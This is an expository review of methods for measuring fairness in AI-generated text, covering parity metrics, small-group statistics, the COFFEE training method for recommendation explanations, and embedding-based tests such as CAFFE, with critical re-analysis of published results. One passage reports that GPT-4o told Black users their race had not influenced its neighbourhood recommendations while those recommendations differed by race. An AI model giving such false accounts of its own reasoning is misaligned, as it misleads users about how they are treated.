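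If $s$ ignores the attribute, score parity has the same form as demographic parity. For example, if $s$ is a toxicity classifier, conversations about Muslims must be no more toxic on average than other conversations. In training, however, a lender adjusts the classifier so that its decisions about a fixed population satisfy parity, while a developer of a dialogue system keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the texts.

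Another choice of $s$ turns the definition into equal error rates:

$$s(D,A) = |A-v(D)|$$

Here $v(D)$ is 1 if the dialogue mentions the attribute, for example with a word such as "she" or "woman", and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 when the system fails to mention the attribute where it should or mentions it where it shouldn't. Three invented systems show how this score differs from demographic parity.

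| System | Gap in use of female words | Errors when the subject is a woman | Other errors | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the right words | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Never uses female words | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Uses female words at random, half the time | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The system that is always correct fails demographic parity on female words, while the other two pass. Requiring equal error rates fixes this, but the system that guesses still passes, so an auditor needs to check the error rates as well as the gap between groups.

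Sicilia and Alikhani used the error-based score to test systems that play a guessing game. Each system asks questions to identify a secret object in a photograph, and "Is it the woman on the left?" is a sensible question only if the photograph contains a woman. In the training data, photographs with men outnumbered those with women by two to one. They treated female gender as relevant to a photograph if every human dialogue about that photograph used a female word, and applied the same rule to male gender.

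The three training methods compared all included self-play, in which the system learns from games against an automated partner. Two human annotators also each read 50 dialogues per method and judged whether the system used gendered words correctly.

| Training | Gap in error rates, female (points) | Gap in error rates, male (points) | Correct according to annotators, female | Correct according to annotators, male |
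|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 52.6 | 23.7 | 52% | 72% |
| Self-play with human dialogues mixed in | 29.1 | 14.7 | 68% | 64% |
| The same, with the human dialogues balanced by gender | 35.8 | 2.3 | 66% | 66% |

Mixing in human dialogues reduced both gaps, even though those dialogues came from the unbalanced data. Balancing them reduced the male gap further but increased the female one. Sicilia and Alikhani had predicted that balancing could do harm because removing dialogues leaves less data to learn from.

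The annotators rated the two genders about equally after either method, but the female gap remained at 29.1 points or more. The annotators' figures compare women with men, whereas each gap compares photographs where a gender is relevant with photographs where it isn't. The experiment covered one game, and most of its results come from a single training run.

Sicilia and Alikhani also proved that a small average difference between system and reference scores on individual dialogues limits the gap between groups. Suppose the reference dialogues have no parity gap, half of them involve the attribute, and the system's scores differ from the reference scores by 0.1 on average. The system's parity gap is then at most 0.2, because the average differences in the two halves add up to 0.2 and, in the worst case, shift the halves' average scores in opposite directions.

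### More than two groups

Score parity compares each group with everyone else, so an auditor would calculate separate gaps for Black, White and Asian people. Demographic parity difference (DPD) instead averages the gaps between every pair of groups. In Wang and colleagues' restaurant data, the protected attribute is the restaurant's price band, and the original model's explanations mention an average of 3.26, 3.68 and 4.03 features for the three bands. The gaps between pairs are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.77, so the DPD is 0.51.

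With three groups, DPD is two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest averages, so the middle group's average can fall anywhere between them without changing DPD.

The table shows how much averaging dilutes a gap that affects only one group, as in the earlier example of ten countries. The groups are equally large, and every text for one group scores 4 while all other texts score 5.

| Measure | 2 groups | 3 groups | 10 groups |
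|---|---|---|---|
| DPD | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| G.F., before rescaling the scores | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Largest gap between any two groups | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum of the groups' gaps from the overall average | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.80 |

The sum in the last row grows with the number of groups even though the disadvantaged group's score stays the same. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, which draws its metrics from a review of 146 papers, found this fault in two influential classifier metrics, which add up gaps without dividing by the number of groups. A third metric divides a sum over pairs of groups by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. Values of these three metrics are therefore not comparable between, say, gender and religion.

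The same study recommends publishing the result for each group and using at least one measure that keeps its sign. Of the 15 metrics it tested that work with more than two groups, only two keep their sign. For DPD, a table of group averages meets both recommendations.

### Small groups and intersections

The largest gap avoids dilution, but it is sensitive to chance. Small groups have unreliable averages, and the more groups there are, the more likely one is to look unusually good or bad. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six ways to summarise differences between groups, including the largest gap and the variance. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups.

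For the variance, they calculated the error exactly. Let $\mu_k$ be group $k$'s true average, $Y_k$ its measured average and $\sigma_k$ the standard error of the measurement. With $K$ groups,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

In one of their simulations, a classifier had a true accuracy of 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance between groups was zero. But each $\sigma_k^2$ is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies typically differ from their average by nearly 6 percentage points.

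The remedy is to estimate the last term and subtract it. For text scores, this means estimating each group's standard error from the variation among its users. Uncertainty intervals commonly come from the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. This resampling adds random variation of its own, so the intervals need a second correction. In 1,000 repetitions of the simulation with equal groups, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true variance with one correction or none, but contained it 99.7% of the time with both.

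Lum and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts high incomes from American census records. They measured how often it recognised people who had high incomes, across eight age groups, five racial groups and their 40 combinations. The uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero. The data were therefore not enough to establish a difference, though the classifier may still have been more accurate for some groups than for others.

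Combining attributes to form intersections quickly produces small groups. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) divided 523 users of a job site by degree, experience and field of study into 36 groups, which had a median size of seven and a minimum of one. They measured how well language models' recommendations matched the users' later choices, and found that differences between groups generally grew as they combined more attributes. Some of this growth may be real, since a system can treat women and older people well on average but older women badly. Some may also be the statistical effect of smaller groups that Lum and colleagues describe.

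Rampisela and colleagues also compared inequality between groups with inequality between individuals, using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives equally good recommendations and approaches 1 when a few people receive all the good ones. For film recommendations from one model, the index was 0.13 between 12 intersectional groups but 0.71 between individual users, which shows how much variation group averages can hide. The individual comparison is not counterfactual, because it compares different people rather than two versions of the same person.

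Auditors sometimes leave out small groups to avoid unreliable results, but Lum and colleagues point out that this can exclude the people who are already most marginalised. Switching the attribute is a partial alternative. If a site has only seven older women among its users, an auditor can assign that combination of attributes to thousands of other users and measure how their explanations change. This estimates the effect of the label more reliably, but the quality of the explanations those seven women receive still depends on their own histories and items.

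## The measures applied to recommendation explanations

Wang and colleagues were the first to use the individual distance, the group distance and the demographic parity difference together on explanations. They trained small models to explain recommendations of games, films and restaurants, measured how the explanations differed by gender or price, then retrained the models to reduce the differences. They presented the work at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in December 2023.

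### The reviews and the models

The training text came from customer reviews. Wang and colleagues kept the sentences that describe the item and treated them as the correct explanation for that user and item.

| Data | Users | Items | Reviews | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon video games | 9,511 | 5,173 | 59,374 | User's gender, guessed from the name |
| Amazon films and television | 28,001 | 12,888 | 265,646 | User's gender, guessed from the name |
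| Yelp restaurants | 35,714 | 24,900 | 1,499,291 | Restaurant's price band |

A model that imitates reviews also copies the differences between groups of reviewers. Men's film reviews mention more features than women's, and a model trained on both gives men more detailed explanations. Wang and colleagues accept explanations that differ in style to suit the reader but object to differences in quality, because a woman should not get a less informative explanation just because other women wrote less informative reviews.

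In the restaurant data, the attribute belongs to the item, so the restaurant is the party at risk of unfair treatment. Reviews mention an average of 3.15 features for restaurants in the cheapest price band and 4.38 for those in the most expensive, perhaps because customers pay more attention when they spend more. Wang and colleagues argue that if a restaurant raised its prices and changed nothing else, its explanations should not improve. Otherwise, cheaper restaurants could lose customers to places with more persuasive explanations.

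The explanations came from two text generators, PETER and NRT. PETER is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but it has only two layers. NRT is an older recurrent network. Both learn to write entirely from the reviews. Large language models also learn gender associations from general text, so their gaps may differ in size.

### Feature coverage and human judgement

Wang and colleagues considered several scorers, including length, grammar, redundancy, structure and feature coverage. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate film explanations from 1 to 5 for informativeness, detail and helpfulness. Only feature coverage was consistently related to these ratings, and this held for male and female raters separately.

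The evidence is a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the explanations by coverage, groups them by the rating they received, and checks whether the average ranks of the five groups differ more than chance would produce. The test statistic, $H$, was 39.44 for informativeness, 45.67 for detail and 23.83 for helpfulness, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also took any $H$ above 1 as a sign of strong correlation, which is a mistake. With five groups, $H$ exceeds 1 about 91% of the time even if the ratings have nothing to do with coverage. It also grows with the number of explanations $n$:

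$$H = (n-1)R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in coverage ranks that the ratings account for. An $H$ of 39.44 would mean a share of 13% with 300 explanations and 7% with 600. The ratings do rise with coverage, but the test cannot show that coverage is a close substitute for human judgement. The check also covered only films, although the study uses the same scorer for games and restaurants.

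### Training a model to reduce the gap

To reduce the gap, Wang and colleagues added it to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,|q_a(u,i) - q_{a'}(u,i)|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\lambda$ weights the penalty, and $q_a(u,i)$ is again the average score of the explanations for user $u$ and item $i$ with the attribute set to $a$. The penalty is the same absolute difference that Ind-CF averages over users, so training penalizes Ind-CF directly.

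Ordinary training calculates how a small change to each number inside the model would affect the loss. That doesn't work here, because the model picks whole words at random and the scorer returns only a count. Wang and colleagues instead used a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that needs only the scores of sampled texts. Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes $N$ explanations with the user's real attribute and $N$ with the attribute switched.
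2. The scorer rates them all, which shows which version has the lower average.
3. In the lower-scoring version, explanations with above-average scores earn a positive reward. In the higher-scoring version, those with below-average scores do.
4. The model becomes more likely to write the explanations with positive rewards and less likely to write those with negative ones.

These rewards could close the gap by making the better explanations worse. A weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1 controls this. If $\bar{Q}$ is the average score within a version, the rewards simplify to

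$$r(y) = \frac{\eta}{N}\big(Q(y)-\bar{Q}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad r(y) = -\frac{1-\eta}{N}\big(Q(y)-\bar{Q}\big)$$

for the worse and the better version respectively. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.6, and a user gets explanations with 3, 4 and 5 features as a woman and 5, 6 and 7 as a man. The rewards are −0.20, 0 and 0.20 for the first three and 0.13, 0 and −0.13 for the others. The push to improve the woman's explanations is therefore one and a half times as strong as the push to shorten the man's.

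Wang and colleagues used 0.6 for PETER on the two Amazon datasets. They used 0.5, which favours neither direction, for PETER on the restaurant dataset and for NRT on all three datasets. They first trained each model without the penalty, then froze the user, item and attribute vectors and trained the rest with the penalty for one pass through the data.

The method is called COFFEE. A variant, COFFEE-NT, trains on the number of features plus the number of words, because longer explanations tend to mention more features.

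### Results for video games

Wang and colleagues compared COFFEE with the raw PETER model and five alternatives. The adversary model removes traces of gender from the user's vector. The balanced-data method drops reviews from the training set until men's and women's average coverage is nearly equal. Back-translation translates the training text into Chinese and back, which makes it more uniform. The attribute-vector model, which is the starting point for COFFEE, stores gender separately but has no fairness penalty. The hidden-attribute model is the attribute-vector model with the gender vector disabled during generation.

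The table also shows how closely the explanations match users' real reviews. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-2 count shared sequences of words, and BERTScore compares meaning. Higher scores are better for all three.

| Model | Ind-CF | Grp-CF | DPD | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | – | – | 1.18 | 1.49 | 5.37 | 14.14 | 6.53 |
| Adversary | – | – | 0.62 | 1.50 | 3.96 | 12.84 | 6.12 |
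| Balanced data | – | – | 1.13 | 1.51 | 4.66 | 13.91 | 4.28 |
| Back-translation | – | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | 2.08 | 9.55 | 5.42 |
| Hidden attribute | – | – | 0.63 | 1.52 | 3.86 | 12.72 | 5.26 |
| Attribute vector | 2.68 | 0.75 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 4.45 | 14.08 | 5.78 |
| COFFEE | 1.26 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.58 | 3.98 | 14.12 | 6.34 |
| COFFEE-NT | 1.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.24 | 3.70 | 14.02 | 6.27 |

Giving the model an attribute vector widened the gap between men and women from 1.18 features to 1.40. COFFEE-NT then reduced the gap to 0.08, Grp-CF from 0.75 to 0.01, and Ind-CF from 2.68 to 1.15. Balancing the training data equalized the averages in the reviews but barely helped equalize them in the explanations.

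Wang and colleagues wrote that COFFEE significantly outperforms the alternatives on every fairness measure. For DPD on games, this is true only of COFFEE-NT. Plain COFFEE has a DPD of 0.68, slightly worse than three simpler methods, although those methods reduce BERTScore more. COFFEE-NT adds the number of words to the number of features without rescaling either. Because an explanation has far more words than features, the training mostly equalises length.

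The main evidence for the claim that COFFEE preserves quality is BERTScore, which hardly changed. ROUGE-2 fell by 31% and BLEU-4 by 17% from the raw model to COFFEE-NT. Some loss is unavoidable, because these scores measure similarity to the user's own review. If a woman's review mentions few features, a more detailed explanation will match it less well.

It is also unclear whether COFFEE-NT mainly improved women's explanations or shortened men's, because Wang and colleagues reported only the overall average and the gap. If men and women had equal numbers of test cases and men's average stayed higher, the group averages would be as follows.

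| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.12 | 5.94 |
| Attribute vector | 6.48 | 5.08 |
| COFFEE-NT | 6.31 | 6.23 |

Compared with the attribute-vector model, women gain 1.15 features and men lose 0.17. Compared with the raw model, the one a shop would be replacing, women gain only 0.29 and men lose 0.81.

### Films, restaurants and the second generator

The other experiments gave similar results. In the table, each arrow runs from the attribute-vector model to COFFEE-NT.

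| Generator and data | Ind-CF | Grp-CF | DPD | DPD of the raw model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETER, films | 1.47 → 1.16 | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.37 → 0.00 | 0.57 |
| PETER, restaurants | 1.50 → 0.54 | 0.44 → 0.03 | 0.64 → 0.03 | 0.51 |
| NRT, games | 6.70 → 0.77 | 1.46 → 0.02 | 1.65 → 0.04 | 1.42 |
| NRT, films | 1.74 → 1.10 | 0.14 → 0.04 | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.46 |
| NRT, restaurants | 1.58 → 0.69 | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.02 | 0.56 |

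The starting value for NRT on games looks odd. Switching gender changes the number of features in an explanation by 6.70 on average, more than the average number of features itself (6.23), while the group averages change by only 1.46. To produce these figures, switching gender would have to change coverage roughly threefold, upwards for some users and downwards for others.

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced Ind-CF by about 77% and BERTScore by about 3%. The caption to the graph of these results gives a starting Ind-CF of 12.42 for PETER, but the results tables give 2.68 for games and 1.47 for films. The appendix also gives 2.68 for games, so the caption's figure is probably wrong.

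### Why Ind-CF can fall without less bias

Each average covers only three explanations, so random variation inflates Ind-CF. Wang and colleagues did not measure Ind-CF between two sets of explanations written under the same gender, so an unknown share of each of the two values, 2.68 and 1.15, is due to chance.

The training can lower Ind-CF by reducing only the part due to chance. Suppose gender has no effect, and a model usually mentions five features but occasionally two or eight. An explanation with eight features raises the average for its version above the other's, and one with two lowers it below, so the training makes both less likely. The model ends up mentioning five features nearly every time, and its Ind-CF falls even though there was no bias to remove.

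Random differences largely cancel out over thousands of test cases, so chance cannot explain the fall in Grp-CF on games. The training removed a real effect of the gender vector there. The remaining Ind-CF of 1.15 could come from random variation or from effects that help some users and harm others.

The fall in DPD suggests that explanations also became more uniform between users. In the attribute-vector model for games, switching gender can account for at most 0.75 of the 1.40 gap, so at least 0.65 came from differences between men's and women's histories and items. The penalty does not target these differences, because it compares only two versions of the same user. Yet their contribution fell to at most 0.09 under COFFEE-NT. A model that writes explanations of similar length for everyone would produce this result, but its explanations would be somewhat less personalised.

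### The human ratings

In the final experiment, human raters read explanations from the film data. Each questionnaire showed a film's title and two explanations, one for the real user and one for the same user with the gender switched. Wang and colleagues collected 150 valid questionnaires for the raw model and 150 for COFFEE, and calculated Ind-CF from the ratings.

| Quality | Ind-CF, raw | Ind-CF, COFFEE | Average rating, raw | Average rating, COFFEE |
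|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.848 | 0.567 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| Detail | 0.819 | 0.644 | 2.52 | 2.38 |
| Helpfulness | 0.886 | 0.579 | 2.59 | 2.56 |

The differences fell by 21% to 35%, and the average ratings stayed between "somewhat" and "moderate". These are the only results that do not depend on counting features, but they have several problems.

The raw model has no gender vector to switch, and Wang and colleagues did not say how they produced its counterfactual explanations for the human raters. "Raw" here may mean the attribute-vector model without the penalty.

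The number of questionnaires is also uncertain. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average over 150 questionnaires must be a multiple of 1/150. The raw model's three Ind-CF values are not multiples of 1/150, but they match 89/105, 86/105 and 93/105, which suggests that they come from 105 questionnaires.

Each questionnaire contained one explanation per version, so the differences include random variation between texts and inconsistency in the rater's marks. The differences are also absolute, so they cannot show whether raters preferred the explanations written for men. For films, switching gender had changed the groups' average coverage by only 0.10 features, so there may have been little group bias for raters to notice.

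### Detailed text without reasons

Wang and colleagues give example explanations for two users who had bought the same Wii controller. Chadwick writes detailed reviews, and the raw model gave him a three-sentence explanation. Noemi writes short reviews, and the raw model gave her "the controller worked very well". After COFFEE training, her explanation also had three sentences, including "i love the feel of the box".

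Noemi's new explanation is longer, but it reads like another customer's review and gives no reason for recommending the controller to her. *FIRE* (2025) criticises models trained on reviews because they often produce vague sentiment, generic praise or irrelevant details instead of the reasons behind the recommendation. Equal feature coverage therefore means that men and women get equally detailed text, which may not explain the recommendation to either group.

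### Recommenders built on large language models

Research on fairness in recommendation has since moved to large language models, but most of it measures which items the models recommend. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the tests into four kinds, which check whether the list changes with a sensitive attribute, whether the change makes the list less useful to the user, whether outcomes are equal in a particular field such as job matching, and whether items get a fair share of exposure. Researchers use explanations mainly to diagnose problems with the list, such as a preference for popular items. Ma and colleagues also found that many studies report only a single run, so the stability of their results is unknown.

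*FairEval* (2025) measures how much the recommended films or songs overlap when a prompt mentions different identities and personalities, and Rotar and colleagues measured overlap similarly for jobs and news. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the dialect of the request. Llama 3.1 70B recommended 5.9 more Indian restaurants out of 20 when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it was in American English. The models in that study returned only names, so there were no explanations to compare.

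*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) measures explanations for fairness between items. The explanations show users which parts of their history led to a recommendation, and the study found that one existing method can misrepresent how popular the user's tastes are.

Two studies compared the wording that different groups receive. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) asked chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods. Even when only the dialect of the request changed, the descriptions stressed lenient admissions for Hispanic users and part-time work for Black users, although all users had expressed the same concern about cost. The recommended places could also differ between groups, so some of these descriptions may simply have been accurate. The researchers listed the words most associated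 with each group, which shows how the wording differed but not by how much.

They also asked the chatbots whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. When GPT-4o told Black users that it had not, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no sign of identity. None of the three fairness measures would detect such false denials if the scorer does not measure whether an explanation is true, because a model that gave every group the same false denial would have a gap of zero.

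Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o recommend ten products to each of 15 groups defined by race and gender and give two sentences of reasons for each product. They removed explicit identity words and trained classifiers to tell the groups apart. Accuracy averaged 98% for race and 70% for gender. But the classifiers read the product names together with the reasons, and the prompt had asked why the product would suit that group, so the results cannot show whether GPT-4o would explain the same product differently to different groups. To test that, an auditor would have to keep the product the same, change only the user's identity, and generate several explanations for each version.

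Other studies asked readers for their opinions. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) surveyed 759 people. Participants were more willing to watch a recommended film when the explanation linked it to films they had seen than when the explanation was generic. People with the same viewing history and the same type of explanation got identical text, so the experiment could not show whether gender affected what the model wrote.

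Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, measured something closer to a demographic parity difference. They asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate descriptions of their own musical taste, which three language models had written from their listening histories. Each person also rated five descriptions of other people's taste, and the researchers subtracted the median of those ratings from the person's ratings of their own descriptions to adjust for how generous or harsh each rater was. Women's adjusted ratings were lower than men's by 0.07 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the model. With 23 women and 40 men, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

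Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, measured how much explanations change when a user's history changes. They added random clicks, shuffled the order of events or deleted details, but did not change any user's demographic attributes. They then compared the new explanation with the original on a scale where 1 means identical. Four models averaged about 0.51, and severe changes to the history lowered the score by only 1.7% more than mild ones. This would be expected if much of the difference came from rerunning the model.

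*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) compares feature coverage between groups with the protected attribute disclosed, withheld and swapped, but it studies explanations of decisions such as loan refusals rather than recommendations.

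## Comparing the two texts directly

Feature coverage, sentiment and length each capture one kind of difference. An auditor who doesn't know in advance what might differ can instead measure the distance between the two texts directly. The simplest way is to count the words they share.

### Word overlap and masking

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words,

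$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The value is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. BLEU uses unbroken runs of words instead. Let $p_k$ be the share of the first text's $k$-word runs that also occur in the second. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty that falls below 1 if the first text is shorter. BLEU can change when the texts trade places, so an auditor can calculate it both ways and keep the lower value. Researchers usually compare a machine's text with one written by a person, as Wang and colleagues did with real reviews. Counterfactual ROUGE and BLEU compare the two versions of a counterfactual pair with each other.

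Suppose a lender's system explains a decision to a loan officer: "She repaid her loan, so we approve her request." The table compares this sentence with three that the system might write when the applicant is a man. Masking replaces every pronoun for the applicant with the same neutral token before the comparison.

| Version for a man | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L, masked | BLEU | BLEU, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
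| He repaid his loan, so we approve his request. | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| He repaid his loan, so we refuse his request. | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| We can grant this request because his earlier debt is paid off. | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the sentences share six of their nine words in order ("repaid", "loan", "so", "we", "approve" and "request"), so ROUGE-L is 12/18, or 0.67. They also share three of eight two-word runs, two of seven three-word runs and one of six four-word runs, which gives a BLEU of 0.33. The sentences differ only in pronouns that English grammar requires, and masking removes these differences.

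Even after masking, ROUGE-L can be higher between an approval and a refusal than between two approvals. In the other two rows, the refusal scores 0.89 because it differs from the approval by one word, while an approval in different wording scores 0.19. A decisive word also affects the score less in longer texts. If two 300-word letters differ only in "approve" and "refuse", ROUGE-L is 0.997.

An auditor has to decide which words to mask. Pronouns, names and titles are easy choices if the text only repeats them from the prompt. Masking occupations is riskier because it would hide the stereotype if a system advises women to become nurses and men to become doctors.

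### Distances between embeddings

Comparing meanings instead of words avoids penalising every change of wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine distance depends on the angle $\theta$ between two arrows, and Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between their tips:

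$$d_{\cos} = 1-\cos\theta = 1-\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|\,\|\mathbf{w}\|} \qquad d_{\text{euc}} = \sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-w_i)^2}$$

For the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the cosine distance is 0.04. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{0.04+0.04}$, or about 0.28. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Many embedding models return vectors of length 1, as these two are. Expanding the square then gives

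$$d_{\text{euc}}^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\cos\theta = 2\,d_{\cos}$$

Each distance can therefore be calculated from the other, and both rank pairs of texts in the same order, so getting the same result with both does not independently confirm it.

Like Ind-CF, the two distances do not show which group is worse off. The values also depend on the embedding model, so a cosine distance of 0.1 has no fixed meaning.

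Comparing embeddings can also miss a decisive word. An embedding summarises a whole text, so a letter approving a loan and a letter refusing one can have similar embeddings because they share a topic, a tone and most of their content.

### CAFFE and its pass mark

An auditor who wants to pass or fail each pair has to choose a minimum similarity. CAFFE, the testing framework in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, lets the tester choose this threshold. The paper uses 0.7 in a worked example and 0.9 in its experiments.

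The test prompts come from CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs that apply a stereotype to one group and then to another. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, and two researchers corrected the results by hand. The same model then turned these into pairs of prompts for four kinds of request, such as questions and recommendations. The researchers stopped at about twelve pairs per topic and kind of request because further prompts added little new vocabulary. This produced 72,384 prompt pairs.

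They sent a sample of 10,858 pairs to GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and compared the replies using three measures:

- Cosine similarity between embeddings from BERT.
- Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which represents texts by patterns in which words occur together.
- Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which represents each text as a mixture of topics.

The measures gave very different results for the same replies. With a pass mark of 0.9, LSA failed 75% of GPT-4o mini's pairs, 89% of Mistral's and 93% of Llama's. BERT similarity failed less than 10% for every model, and LDA's failure rates were mostly in between.

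The researchers adopted LSA because it flagged the most pairs, but by that criterion a measure that flagged every pair would rank first. Nobody had labelled which pairs were actually unfair, so LSA's higher count could mean that it is more sensitive or that it raises more false alarms.

The 0.9 similarity threshold was justified by a convention in fairness research that tolerates deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equity. But the gap between LSA and BERT scores shows that a deviation of 0.1 means something different on each scale. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. In a larger run on question answering, 71% of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed at 0.9, but the median similarity was 0.825, so most would have passed at 0.8.

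In that larger run, the researchers compared CAFFE with METAL, an earlier framework that checks whether a model's output stays consistent after changes such as swapping genders. The table gives the share of tests that Llama 2 failed.

| Task | METAL | CAFFE |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity detection | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The researchers concluded that CAFFE is better at finding unfair behaviour, but they used METAL's published figures instead of running both frameworks on the same prompts. The higher failure rates could therefore reflect different prompts or a stricter criterion. The researchers also report no comparison of two replies to the same prompt, so some pairs may have failed only because the models' replies vary each time.

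A difference may be harmless even when the group causes it. One of CAFFE's example pairs asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men in one prompt and straight men in the other. A thoughtful answer about gay men might discuss prejudice that straight men do not face, and the pair could fail for that reason. The researchers acknowledge that some differences are appropriate and that a similarity measure can miss subtle bias, so they leave the final judgement to the tester.

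### Feedback on student essays

Running a model again on unchanged inputs provides a baseline for embedding distances. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, included such a run when they tested whether gender affects the feedback that language models give on school essays. They asked six models for feedback on 600 real essays containing gendered words.

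Their first experiment used implicit cues. They used a list of 192 word pairs to replace male words with female ones in 300 essays and female words with male ones in the other 300, then checked the edits by hand. A student's "he wants to be a cowboy" might become "she wants to be a cowgirl". The second experiment used explicit cues. The essay stayed the same, and the prompt described its author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school.

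Du and colleagues converted each piece of feedback into an embedding of 3,072 numbers and calculated the average distance between the two versions. They then ran a permutation test:

1. Pool the feedback from both versions.
2. Shuffle it and divide it into two new groups of equal size.
3. Calculate the average distance between these groups.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and check how unusual the real distance is among the shuffled ones.

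If gender makes no difference, the cosine distance for the real grouping should be similar to the distances for shuffled groupings. As a further check, each model gave feedback on 300 unedited essays a second time, and the same test was run on the two sets of feedback. The table shows how far the real grouping's distance exceeded the shuffled average.

| Model | Male words to female | Female words to male | John or Emily | Same essays again |
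|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0094 | −0.0002 | 0.0070 | −0.0002 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0091 | −0.0013 | 0.0164 | −0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0084 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.0076 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0107 | −0.0003 | −0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0075 | −0.0003 | 0.0295 | 0.0003 |

Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models, while the reverse change had no significant effect on any of them. The description of the author changed the feedback of only the two GPT models and Llama. For these three, the feedback for Alex also differed from that for both John and Emily.

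The shifts from male to female words are at least 25 times as large as the differences between repeated runs, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The shifts are still small, and for GPT-5 mini the shift adds about 6% to the repeated run's average distance of 0.161. Statistical significance alone would have been a poor guide, because three models' repeated runs also differed significantly, though by at most 0.0003.

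The feedback may have shifted only because it repeated the essay's words. One set of essays was about the Seagoing Cowboys, and after the swap GPT-4o mini praised the student's passion for the "Seagoing Cowgirls". Changing that phrase changes the embedding even if the advice stays the same. Repeated runs on unedited essays cannot reveal this effect, because those essays contain no swapped words. Du and colleagues argued that shuffling accounts for quoted text, but the swapped words occur in only one of the two original groups. Masking the gendered words in the feedback before embedding it would show how much of the shift remains.

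Similarly, feedback in the second experiment that greets the student as "John" or "Emily" would differ even if the advice were identical. The type of school changed along with the name and pronouns, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of gender either.

The published figures also leave some doubt about which distances the test averaged. The formula pairs the two pieces of feedback on each essay. Shuffling would then mostly pair feedback on different essays, some about driverless cars and others about Venus, so the shuffled average should be much higher. But in GPT-5 mini's repeated run the real average was 0.1610 and the shuffled average was 0.1612, which suggests that the test averaged the distances for every possible pairing between the groups. If so, the test detects a shift in the feedback as a whole but could miss changes that affect individual essays in different ways.

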